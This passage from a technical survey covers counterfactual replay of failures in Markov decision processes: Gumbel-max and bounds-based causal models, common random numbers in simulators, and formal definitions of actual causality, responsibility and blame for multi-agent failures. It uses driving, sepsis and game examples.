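| **Probability that braking would also have crashed** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0** |

In each column, the car crashes with probability 0.5 if it keeps its speed and 0.2 if it brakes. The car crashed at constant speed, so only the first two rows remain possible. If $x$ is the probability of a crash either way, the probability that braking would also have crashed the car is $x / 0.5$. Since $x$ can be as low as 0 but cannot exceed 0.2, the total probability of a crash under braking, this probability is between 0 and 0.4.

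More data would not narrow this range. Test drivers who repeated each action a million times would learn only the two crash rates, because a car cannot both keep its speed and brake in the same drive. Averaging the counterfactual answers cannot show which assumption is right either, because under both, the car would have crashed with braking in 20% of all drives. Under shared luck, these are 40% of the drives that crashed at constant speed and none of the others. Under opposed luck, they are none of the drives that crashed at constant speed and 40% of the others.

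The right answer depends on facts about traffic that the two crash rates leave out. Luck is shared if the only danger is a vehicle ahead that sometimes stops too abruptly for braking to prevent a crash. It could be opposed if braking mainly risks a collision from behind, and drivers behind pay more attention when they notice trouble ahead. Braking would then be safest in the drives where keeping speed ends in a crash. Whichever model is right, braking would have avoided this crash with a probability of at least 0.6.

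### The Gumbel-max model

Researchers often assume one causal model to get a single answer instead of a range. When there are only two possible outcomes, some epidemiologists assume an action that lowers the overall risk never harms anyone who would otherwise have been safe. This assumption sets the third row of the table to zero and makes the answer 0.4. Oberst and Sontag knew of no equivalent for variables with more than two values, such as the states of an MDP, so they proposed one called counterfactual stability.

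Suppose that outcome $i$ happened. It had probability $p_i$ under the action taken and would have had probability $p'_i$ under the alternative. Stability means that the alternative would not have led to a different outcome $j$ if

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

In other words, the result can change only to an outcome that has become more likely relative to the one that happened.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The action taken led to state 2. One causal model that fits these numbers implies that the alternative would have led to state 3, and another implies state 4. State 3 is an odd answer, and stability rules it out, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely while leaving state 2 as likely as before.

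The Gumbel-max model satisfies stability. It gives each possible next state $j$ a random number $g_j$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the state with the highest total:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \{\log p(j \mid s_t, a_t) + g_j\}$$

With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its transition probability. To replay a step, a program draws many sets of numbers and keeps those that reproduce the observed next state. It then repeats the calculation with the kept sets and the new action's probabilities. Another state can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to the observed state's, which is why the model is stable.

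In the braking example, the two outcomes are equally likely at constant speed, so the car crashes whenever $g_{\text{crash}}$ is larger than $g_{\text{safe}}$. When the car brakes, it crashes only if $g_{\text{crash}}$ is larger by at least $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Any values that cause a crash under braking therefore also cause one at constant speed, so this is a case of shared luck. Given a crash at constant speed, the probability that the car would still have crashed if it had braked is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

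That answer follows from an assumption, not from evidence about the road. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot distinguish their model from any other with the same transition probabilities. They left open whether other stable models exist, and Haugh and Singal showed that they do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), which applies Oberst and Sontag's model to text, acknowledges this and defends the choice as simple and widely adopted.

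Stability can also allow implausible answers. Haugh and Singal consider a treatment that leaves the probability of a bad outcome at 0.2, lowers that of a middle outcome from 0.3 to 0.2, and raises that of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability permits the answer that an untreated patient who had the middle outcome would have had the bad one if treated. This is because the treatment makes the bad outcome more likely relative to the middle one.

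A replay also depends on correct transition probabilities. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They learned an MDP from the patients' records, deliberately leaving out glucose levels and diabetes, and trained a new treatment policy on it. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The replays were just as optimistic on average, but they identified individual cases to check. About 10% of the patients had died under the original treatment but lived in most of their replays. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the replay predicted a quick discharge because the model did not include glucose. A doctor with the patient's chart could have spotted the mistake, so the replay helped to find a fault in the model even though it was poor evidence about the patient.

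### Bounds over all compatible models

Lally and colleagues compute the range of answers instead of choosing one model. They treat each noise value as a list of what would happen next for every state and action. A causal model is then a probability distribution over these lists. The braking example needs only four lists, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the MDP, so searching through them soon becomes impractical. Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas.

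If what happened had probability $p$, and some outcome has ordinary probability $p'$ under the alternative, its counterfactual probability lies between

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p' - (1-p)}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{p'}{p}\right)$$

If an episode ended in a crash, the probability that the alternative would also have crashed is at most the alternative's risk divided by the risk of what was actually done. An alternative with a tenth of the risk would therefore have avoided the crash with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever the causal model. The formulas are least helpful when the alternative is only slightly safer.

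Wide ranges compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires an outcome's counterfactual probability under another action to be at least its ordinary probability if the outcome happened, and no higher than its ordinary probability if the outcome could have happened but did not.

The motivating example is a case that the Gumbel-max model handles oddly. A system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. The observed move to state 1 gives no reason to favour either state, yet the Gumbel-max model shifts the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Without assumptions, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, but assuming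 monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6.

In the braking example, the two assumptions together give a range from 0.2 to 0.4. Monotonicity raises the lower end to 0.2, the ordinary probability of a crash when braking. Stability does not narrow the range, because Lally and colleagues apply it only to the transition that happened. Oberst and Sontag define stability as a property of the whole causal model, so it must also hold for drives that ended safely at constant speed. It implies that braking would not have caused a crash in those drives, which leaves 0.4 as the only possible answer.

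Monotonicity is also an assumption, and it rules out opposed luck. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption where it is implausible, which often widens the ranges only slightly. In a fairly predictable grid world, the average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a much more random version, it was 0.55 with both and 0.65 with neither, so a typical answer was vague either way.

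They also used the ranges to choose actions that do as well as possible under the least favourable causal model. In the sepsis simulation, these actions had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours their method because it optimises the worst-case value directly. For one patient whose episode ended catastrophically, the Gumbel-max actions did better on average across the possible models, but neither set of actions reliably improved on what had happened.

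So far we have treated the transition probabilities as exact, but in practice we have to estimate them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities known only within a range. Suppose that keeping speed leads to a crash with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and braking with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that braking would also have led to a crash is then between 0.1 and 0.75. Because the upper end is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, we can no longer conclude that braking would probably have prevented the crash. If the estimated ranges contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are correct with at least 90% confidence.

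More data reduces only part of the uncertainty. In one grid world, Lally and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the total reward that a better policy would have earned in past episodes. The bounds averaged 183 and 398 when they estimated the probabilities from 10,000 simulated runs, and 241 and 389 when they used a million. With the exact probabilities, the bounds still averaged 249 and 387, and that gap comes entirely from not knowing the causal model. Lally and colleagues then looked for the fewest action changes that would have been enough despite uncertainty about both the probabilities and the causal model.

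### When the alternative drifts away

An alternative path can move so far from the actual one that the episode no longer provides information about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show when this happens in the Gumbel-max model in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. The model represents chance by assigning a random Gumbel number to each possible next state, and an observed transition gives information only about the states that could have come next. If the alternative leads to entirely different states, their counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary transition probabilities, so the replay becomes a fresh simulation.

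This can happen in a single step. The braking example treated every crash as the same outcome. If the state records the car's speed, a crash at 30 metres per second and one at 25 are different states, and no next state is possible under both actions. The Gumbel-max answer drops from 0.4 to 0.2, although the road has not changed. With the formulas of Lally and colleagues, the two extra assumptions no longer have any effect, and the range returns to 0 to 0.4.

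Some of this drift comes from treating the whole road as one variable. A lorry driver who braked for debris would have done so wherever the agent's car was. If the model gives the lorry its own equation and its own noise, the lorry still brakes in the replay after the agent's car has changed lanes.

Kazemi and colleagues address this by allowing only alternatives that stay connected to the episode. In the strictest version, the possible next states must overlap with those of the actual episode at every step. A looser version requires an overlap at least once within $k$ steps. An algorithm removes any action that could lead outside the permitted region, which also makes the problem smaller. In an epidemic model with $k = 6$, it cut the number of states from 19,355 to 157.

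The restriction limits improvement most when the episode ended very badly. In a four-by-four grid, an agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3, and no alternative did better until $k$ reached 7, which let the agent reach the goal. Sepsis patients who died also needed a large $k$, because saving them depended on changing the first few treatments. For patients who had neither died nor been discharged by the end, the best policy was already available at $k = 3$.

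In the epidemic model, the recorded policy did nothing while an infection spread from one person. Without the restriction, the best single change the search can find is to vaccinate that person immediately, which ends the epidemic. This is good advice, but it follows from how such epidemics generally develop, and the record of this outbreak adds nothing to it.

### Replaying in practice

The most direct method is to save the simulator's state before the failure, restore it, and run it forward with another action and the same random numbers. Researchers often try to keep the random numbers the same by reusing the seed, the starting value that determines the sequence of random numbers a program produces. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains why this fails. Most epidemic simulations take all their random numbers from one sequence,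 so once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later event may receive a different number.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number to check whether the vaccine worked, and that extra draw changes who infects whom afterwards. On the motorway, braking might make the program draw a reaction time for the driver behind, and every other driver would then get a random number that went to someone else in the original episode.

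Their solution is to calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "driver 7 considers changing lanes at second 12". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever else has happened. Adding the useless vaccine also tests whether the chance events were held fixed. If the outcome changes, they were not, but an unchanged outcome does not prove that they were. Some events have no counterpart in the other run, such as an encounter with a driver whom the car meets only after changing lanes.

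A simulator that passes this test gives a definite answer, but that answer still depends on the causal model its programmers chose. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the car crashes if the number is below the crash probability. Any number below 0.2 then causes a crash under both actions, so the luck is again shared and the answer is 0.4. A simulator that represents each driver's decisions has a better basis for its answer. The best action in a replay may also depend on luck that the agent could not have foreseen.

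Hospitals and real roads have no such simulator. Investigators who have only records can estimate transition probabilities and use an SCM if they can describe the situation with a manageable number of states. The formulas of Lally and colleagues are then faster than the Gumbel-max model, which relies on repeated sampling. On a small frozen-lake task, the formulas took 0.4 seconds and the Gumbel-max model took 100. On a sepsis task, they took 688 seconds and the Gumbel-max model took 2,940. After a serious failure, a range is also safer than a single figure, because a wide range shows that the records are not enough to settle the question.

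When states are images, there are too many to list, but a neural network can learn to do the replay. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, November 2026) calls such a network a counterfactual world model. Unlike an ordinary world model, it also takes what really happened as input and predicts how that would have differed. The paper compares this to editing a picture instead of generating a new one. Editing should be easier when the surroundings are hard to predict but the effects of an action are simple.

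The network can be trained on pairs of simulated runs with the same noise. When no such pairs are available, Kim and colleagues train a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They run it backwards from the observed next frame to recover the noise, then forwards from that noise with a different action.

They tested the second approach on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player stands, jumps or ducks to avoid cacti and birds. When the counterfactual model replayed a frame with another action, its error in drawing the obstacles was 2.3, compared with 9.6 for an ordinary world model. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, while those trained with the ordinary model hit 7.9%. The rate for the ordinary model varied so much between training runs that a few bad runs may account for much of the difference.

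Kim and colleagues built the method to train agents, which is less demanding than explaining a failure. They prove that exact counterfactuals from any SCM that fits the transition probabilities give a training signal that is correct on average. In the braking example, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would therefore all work for training, but determining whether braking would have prevented a particular crash requires the correct value.

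How much a recording helps depends on whether the noise is what Kim and colleagues call visible, meaning it can be worked out from what happened, or hidden. The dinosaur's obstacles are visible because they appear in the recorded frames and would have come whether or not it jumped. The reaction of the driver behind to the agent's brake lights is hidden because the lights never came on. A network may still generate a convincing picture of the car stopping safely, but its prediction of that driver's reaction depends on other drives and on an assumption about how chance events in those drives relate to the ones in this drive.

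## Assigning blame to actions and agents

A replay shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To assign blame, an investigator also needs a rule for which actions to change and how to interpret the result. Under the simplest rule, the but-for test from law, an action caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without that action. A simulator can apply this test to each action in turn while holding the chance events fixed.

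### Two drivers who should both have braked

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and can avoid a collision only if both brake. Neither does. If either driver alone had braked, the cars would still have collided. Under the but-for test, neither driver caused the crash, although nobody else was involved.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses another case where the test gives the wrong answer. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, even though it would have shattered without her throw because Billy's aim was just as good.

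Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl dealt with both problems by running the but-for test in altered circumstances. They define an actual cause, an event that made a difference in the particular case, within a structural causal model. An event $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. For some other value $x'$ and some setting $w$ of other variables $W$, the outcome would not have happened with $X = x'$ and $W = w$.
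3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

On the narrow road, $W$ is the other driver's action. If the other driver had braked, whether the cars crashed would have depended on whether this driver braked, so this driver's failure to brake is a cause. By the same argument, the other driver's failure to brake is also a cause.

Without a limit on $W$, too many events would become causes. Billy's throw, for instance, would count as a cause of the bottle shattering, because the bottle would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore added restrictions, and they revised them when critics found counterexamples. The revised definition still gives an awkward result in a voting example. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only A's voters are causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, B's voters become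 causes too.

In Halpern's 2015 version, $W$ can be held fixed only at its actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not. On the narrow road, the other driver actually did not brake, so the 2015 version treats the two failures together as the cause and each failure as only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right and asks instead whether a definition is useful.

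Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of

$$\frac{1}{1+m}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this event. Each driver needs one other change, that the other driver brakes, so each has a degree of 1/2. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

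The six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also shows how much the degrees depend on which changes the model allows. In one example, one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. The voter with three votes has a degree of 1/2, because the other voter could have split the eight votes evenly. If the rules forbade splitting, the three votes could not have changed the outcome and the degree would be 0.

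Investigators can divide responsibility for a failure among agents using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The formula adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it is added. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two automated cars that approach a snowy junction and do not brake. If either car had stopped, that would have been enough to avoid a collision. Had it braked, car A would have stopped with probability 0.8 and car B with probability 0.4. The resulting responsibility is 0.64 for A and 0.24 for B.

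With probability 0.48 only A could have stopped, with probability 0.08 only B could have, and with probability 0.32 either could have. Each car's share of the blame is the probability that it alone could have prevented the crash, plus half of the 0.32. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that both would have slid into the junction anyway, and neither car is responsible for that.

If both cars had perfect brakes, the Shapley value would give each of them 1/2, whether preventing the crash required one car to stop or both. Chockler and Halpern's degree would be 1/2 for each car if both had to stop, but 1 for each if either could have prevented the crash alone.

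### Sharing out a team's poor performance

One crash may be bad luck, so a developer may prefer to ask which agents lower a team's average results. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) starts from the team's inefficiency, $\Delta$, which is the expected return of the best possible joint policy minus that of the actual one. For any group of agents $S$, it defines $\Delta_S$ as the improvement in expected return if the members of $S$ switched to their best policies while the other agents kept theirs.

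The simplest method blames agent $i$ for $\Delta_i$, the improvement it could have made alone. This is the but-for test applied to whole policies. The Shapley value for $n$ agents is

$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S\bigr)$$

The Banzhaf index uses the same differences but gives every group $S$ equal weight. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce average participation, which divides each group's $\Delta_S$ equally among the members who could make a difference in some group, then averages over all groups.

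They compared the methods on a task where four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level. The team gains a point if at least $m$ agents choose the lower level and loses one otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. The table shows the total blame that each formula assigns, as a multiple of the inefficiency.

| Agents who must change ($m$) | Improvement alone | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
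|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The but-for method assigns full blame to each of the four agents if any one of them could have prevented the failure alone. If at least two agents would have had to act differently, it assigns no blame to anyone, as in the narrow road example.

The Shapley value can reward bad behaviour, although it looks like the best method here. Triantafyllou and colleagues list four properties that a method for assigning blame should have. Total blame should equal the inefficiency. Agents who contribute equally should get equal blame, and those who contribute nothing should get none. An agent should not get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's results while the other agents keep theirs. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four,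 and the Shapley value lacks the last one.

They demonstrate this in a grid world where one agent steers and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent plans with an estimate of how reliable its partner is. Under the Shapley value, its blame was not lowest when that estimate was correct, so it could have reduced its blame by misjudging its partner and doing its job worse. Average participation gave the lowest blame for a correct estimate, but it leaves most of the inefficiency unexplained when all four agents have to cooperate (last column of the table).

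An investigator may also have to estimate the agents' policies from records. Blame calculated as the Shapley value of the estimated policies was typically too high, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the records, following the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. This method never gives an agent too much blame, but it leaves more of the inefficiency unexplained as the records get poorer.

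### When later actions depend on earlier ones

In a single episode, changing one action changes what the agents see afterwards, and so what they do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this makes both the but-for test and Halpern's 2015 definition give misleading results. They study teams in which each agent sees only part of the state. An agent's information state is what it bases its decision on at a given moment.

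In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water, and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance, so saving the victim requires changing both decisions. The but-for cause therefore consists of poisoning the water the first time and, oddly, not poisoning it the second time. Halpern's definition avoids including the second decision by holding it fixed.

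Many trained agents behave like this assassin. If an investigator replaces one risky acceleration with braking and then returns control to the policy, the car may accelerate a second later and crash anyway.

Holding later actions fixed causes a problem in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the drink without the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so neither choice could have saved the victim.

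Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. They then compare what each agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the alternative episode. An action belongs to the actual cause if that information is the same, and to the contingency if it differs. The contingency is the set of circumstances under which changing the cause would have helped. In the water example, the first poisoning is the cause, and the second decision is the contingency because the assassin would have found clean water. In the antidote example, changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim, so the smallest set excludes the bodyguard's choice.

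They also correct a loophole in the degree of responsibility. Counting the contingency gives the persistent assassin a degree of 1/2 and one who would have tried only once a degree of 1, so being more determined to kill halves the responsibility. Their formula doesn't count an agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

The experiments use a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. In one game with five cards each, every player always bid the card that matched the prize's value, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative and contingency under which the two agents would have won. In games with six cards each, the agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of the games the agents failed to win, Halpern's definition included in the cause two or more actions that the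 new definition places in the contingency, and the but-for test included three or more. Because this comparison uses the new definition as the standard, it shows how often the definitions disagree but not which is right.

These calculations are slow because the number of possible sets of changes grows very quickly. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) shows that the difficulty also depends on which version of the definition is used. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search that repeatedly chooses a time, an agent and a different action. Once it finds a set of changes that works, it ignores any larger set containing it. For a game of Euchre with ten cards per player, checking every set of up to four changes could take more than 10 billion simulated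 steps, while the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps.

Those figures apply when the chance events are known. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer them with the Gumbel-max model, more than 75% of runs came within 0.25 of the correct degrees, which is a wide margin given that full and half responsibility differ by 0.5. More computing would often not have helped, because the record of the game contained too little information about the chance events.

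This problem does not arise in a deterministic simulator. *AUDITA* (2026) reruns accidents exactly in a simulated multi-robot facility to calculate responsibility scores, then tests other methods against those scores. Even these scores are correct only under the chosen definition of responsibility.

### How one action affects the outcome

A cause may also affect the outcome mostly through what other agents do next. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate sepsis patients treated by an AI system, which recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician, who accepts or overrides it. In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. Replays suggest that overriding the recommendation and giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have succeeded with probability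 0.82.

To find out how, let $Y(a, B)$ be the probability of success with treatment $a$ at step 10 and later actions $B$. The actual treatment and later actions are $a$ and $B$, while $a'$ is the alternative and $B'$ the actions that would have followed it. The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$Y(a',B') - Y(a,B) = \underbrace{Y(a,B') - Y(a,B)}_{\text{through later actions}} + \underbrace{Y(a',B') - Y(a,B')}_{\text{through the patient's state}}$$

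The part through later actions is 0.374, and the part through the patient's state is 0.446. Since the actual treatment failed, $Y(a,B)$ is 0, so 0.374 is the probability that the later treatments alone would have succeeded, without any change at step 10.

The split depends on the order of the changes. Changing the treatment at step 10 before the later actions would still give two parts that add up to 0.82, but their sizes could change, because a drug may help only when the right treatment follows it.

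In a larger experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues took 600 failed treatments and tried every alternative action. They found 8,728 single changes that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They then tried two ways of dividing the part of each change's effect that works through later actions between the clinician and the AI system. Measuring each one's effect separately gave totals that were wrong by up to 95%, while Shapley values always added up to the correct total. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the system more. It reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation, as expected, since a clinician who never overrides the system has no later influence.

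Single figures such as 0.82 again depend on the assumed causal model. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds instead, although the parts might then not add up to the total.

### Important moments

A much cheaper approach is to look for moments when a lot was at stake. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return it will get after action $a$ in state $s$. The method runs an agent many times and makes short clips of the most important states. People who watched clips of Pac-Man agents were better at choosing the stronger agent than people who watched random clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the method for comparison.

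Amir and Amir wanted to summarise behaviour, not find the causes of failures, and importance is a poor guide to causes. The formula does not include the action the agent took. Suppose a car driving beside a lorry estimates a return of 10 for carrying on, 9 for slowing down and −20 for steering into the lorry. The importance is 30, although the car carries on and nothing happens. Earlier, the car estimated 10 for speeding up and 9 for slowing down, and it sped up. The importance was only 1, but speeding up may have put the car next to a lorry that later swerved.

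The estimates come from the agent, so they can contain the same error that caused the failure. An agent that has not learned that tailgating is dangerous will give similar values to tailgating and slowing down, so the moment will look unimportant. Even perfect values would be averages over possible futures, but the cause of a failure depends on the chance events of one episode.

Other importance measures have similar problems. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that looks for critical states, where one action is worth much more than the others. The agent may have taken that action, so a critical state need not contain a mistake. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that escaping danger is important to both good and bad agents, so summaries of their behavior may look the same if they act the same way when in danger.

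An investigator might instead look for moments when the agent was unsure what to do, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy can be high because two actions are equally good, in which case the choice doesn't matter. But agents make many serious mistakes with confidence. Uncertainty and importance can suggest where to start a replay, but only the replay tests whether another action would have changed the outcome.

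### What the agent knew, and who is responsible

Someone can cause harm without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, of whom only one has live bullets, and nobody knows who. After they fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each marksman knew they had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

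Blame in this sense is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before it acted:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{k} \Pr(k) \times \text{responsibility in situation } k$$

The sum runs over the situations that the agent considered possible. A doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure may be fully responsible for the patient's death, but has no blame. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, since the danger is well documented. If the calculation assumes that knowledge, the blame becomes high. The formula doesn't specify which state of knowledge to use, and different legal theories give different answers.

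The sepsis case shows how blame might be divided when several agents are involved. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that one might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for accepting ventilation at step 10. The other 26.5% of the effect comes from what the system would have recommended later.

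The information available to an automated car's agent depends on its developers. If the car changed lanes into a motorcycle that its sensors could not detect, the lane change caused the crash, but the agent could not have predicted it. A low blame score for the agent is then a reason to examine the people who chose the sensors, the training scenarios or the roads where the car would drive.

None of these formulas determines whether developers or operators are morally or legally responsible. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter to moral judgement. Mu and Najib likewise say they are not formalising moral responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from that of who authorised its action. It also describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable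 actions, where no single step was decisive and only the whole group can be the cause. Similar problems arise among agents built on language models, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) connects the work on how effects pass through other agents to these systems.

### Blame without recourse, and recourse without blame

Knowing who was to blame may not reveal how to avoid the failure. Each driver on the narrow road has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but they would still have crashed if only one had braked. They have recourse only together, for example by following a rule that both cars brake whenever they meet. A replay would easily show that the car that could not detect the motorcycle should have stayed in its lane, but the car could not have recognised this at the time.

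Conversely, the easiest action to change may not have been a mistake. In the drawn game of Goofspiel, one agent opened by playing its highest card for the most valuable prize. If it had played its lowest card instead, its team would have won by a point with no other forced change. By the 2022 definition, the opening card was therefore an actual cause of the draw. But playing a high card for a valuable prize is sensible, and the low card would have worked because of the order in which the later prizes appeared and the cards the opponents played, neither of which the agent could have known in advance.

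Suppose a lorry driver pulls out without looking and hits an automated car that was driving correctly. The lorry driver is to blame, but the car's developers can change only how the car drives. They may find that slowing down slightly three seconds earlier would have left enough room to avoid the collision, which would be useful to know even though the car did nothing wrong.

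## Finding the fewest action changes that would have avoided failure

Developers have to search through alternative actions to discover that the car should have slowed down three seconds earlier. A 20-second drive with five actions and one decision per second has $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible action sequences. Many of them would have avoided the crash, but a sequence that differs from the recorded one at every second doesn't show where the drive went wrong. Researchers therefore look for sequences that avoid the failure with few changes. This also makes the search smaller, since only 76,081 sequences differ from the recorded one in three actions or fewer.

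### The best outcome within k changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, fix the number of changes and ask for the best outcome. If $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$ and $a'_t$ the alternative, the problem over $T$ steps is

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t} R(s'_t, a'_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{with} \quad \bigl|\{t : a'_t \neq a_t\}\bigr| \le k$$

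The expression on the right counts the steps at which the two sequences differ. The replay starts in the same state as the real episode. The expectation uses the counterfactual transition probabilities computed with the Gumbel-max model.

Dynamic programming solves problems of this kind by working backwards. It finds the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action given those results, and so on. The actions still allowed here also depend on how many changes the replay has already used, so Tsirtsis and colleagues add a counter for those changes to the state. A car in the right-hand lane then has separate table entries for having one change left and having none.

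Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. Then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max \begin{cases} R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_{T-r}(s' \mid s, a_{T-r})\, h(s', r-1, c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq a_{T-r}} \bigl[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_{T-r}(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \bigr] \end{cases}$$

The first line repeats the recorded action and keeps all $c$ changes for later. The second takes the best different action, which uses one change. When $c = 0$, only the first line applies. The value of the best solution is $h(s_0, T, k)$.

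For $n$ states, $m$ actions, $T$ steps and $k$ changes, the number of calculations is proportional to $n^2 m T k$. Five states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes need about 16,500 calculations, which is trivial. But if the state consists of five quantities, each with ten possible values, there are 100,000 states and $n^2$ is 10 billion.

### A drive with two decisions

Suppose a car kept a constant speed at two successive decisions and then hit the lorry in front. At the first decision, another vehicle blocks the right lane, so the only alternative is to brake. In the replay, braking leaves a gap ahead with probability 0.6 and a van close behind with probability 0.4. Keeping the same speed always leads to the position the car was actually in, because the chance events stay the same. The table gives invented probabilities of avoiding a crash after the second decision.

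| Situation at the second decision | Carry on | Brake | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lorry (what happened) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gap ahead | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Van close behind | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

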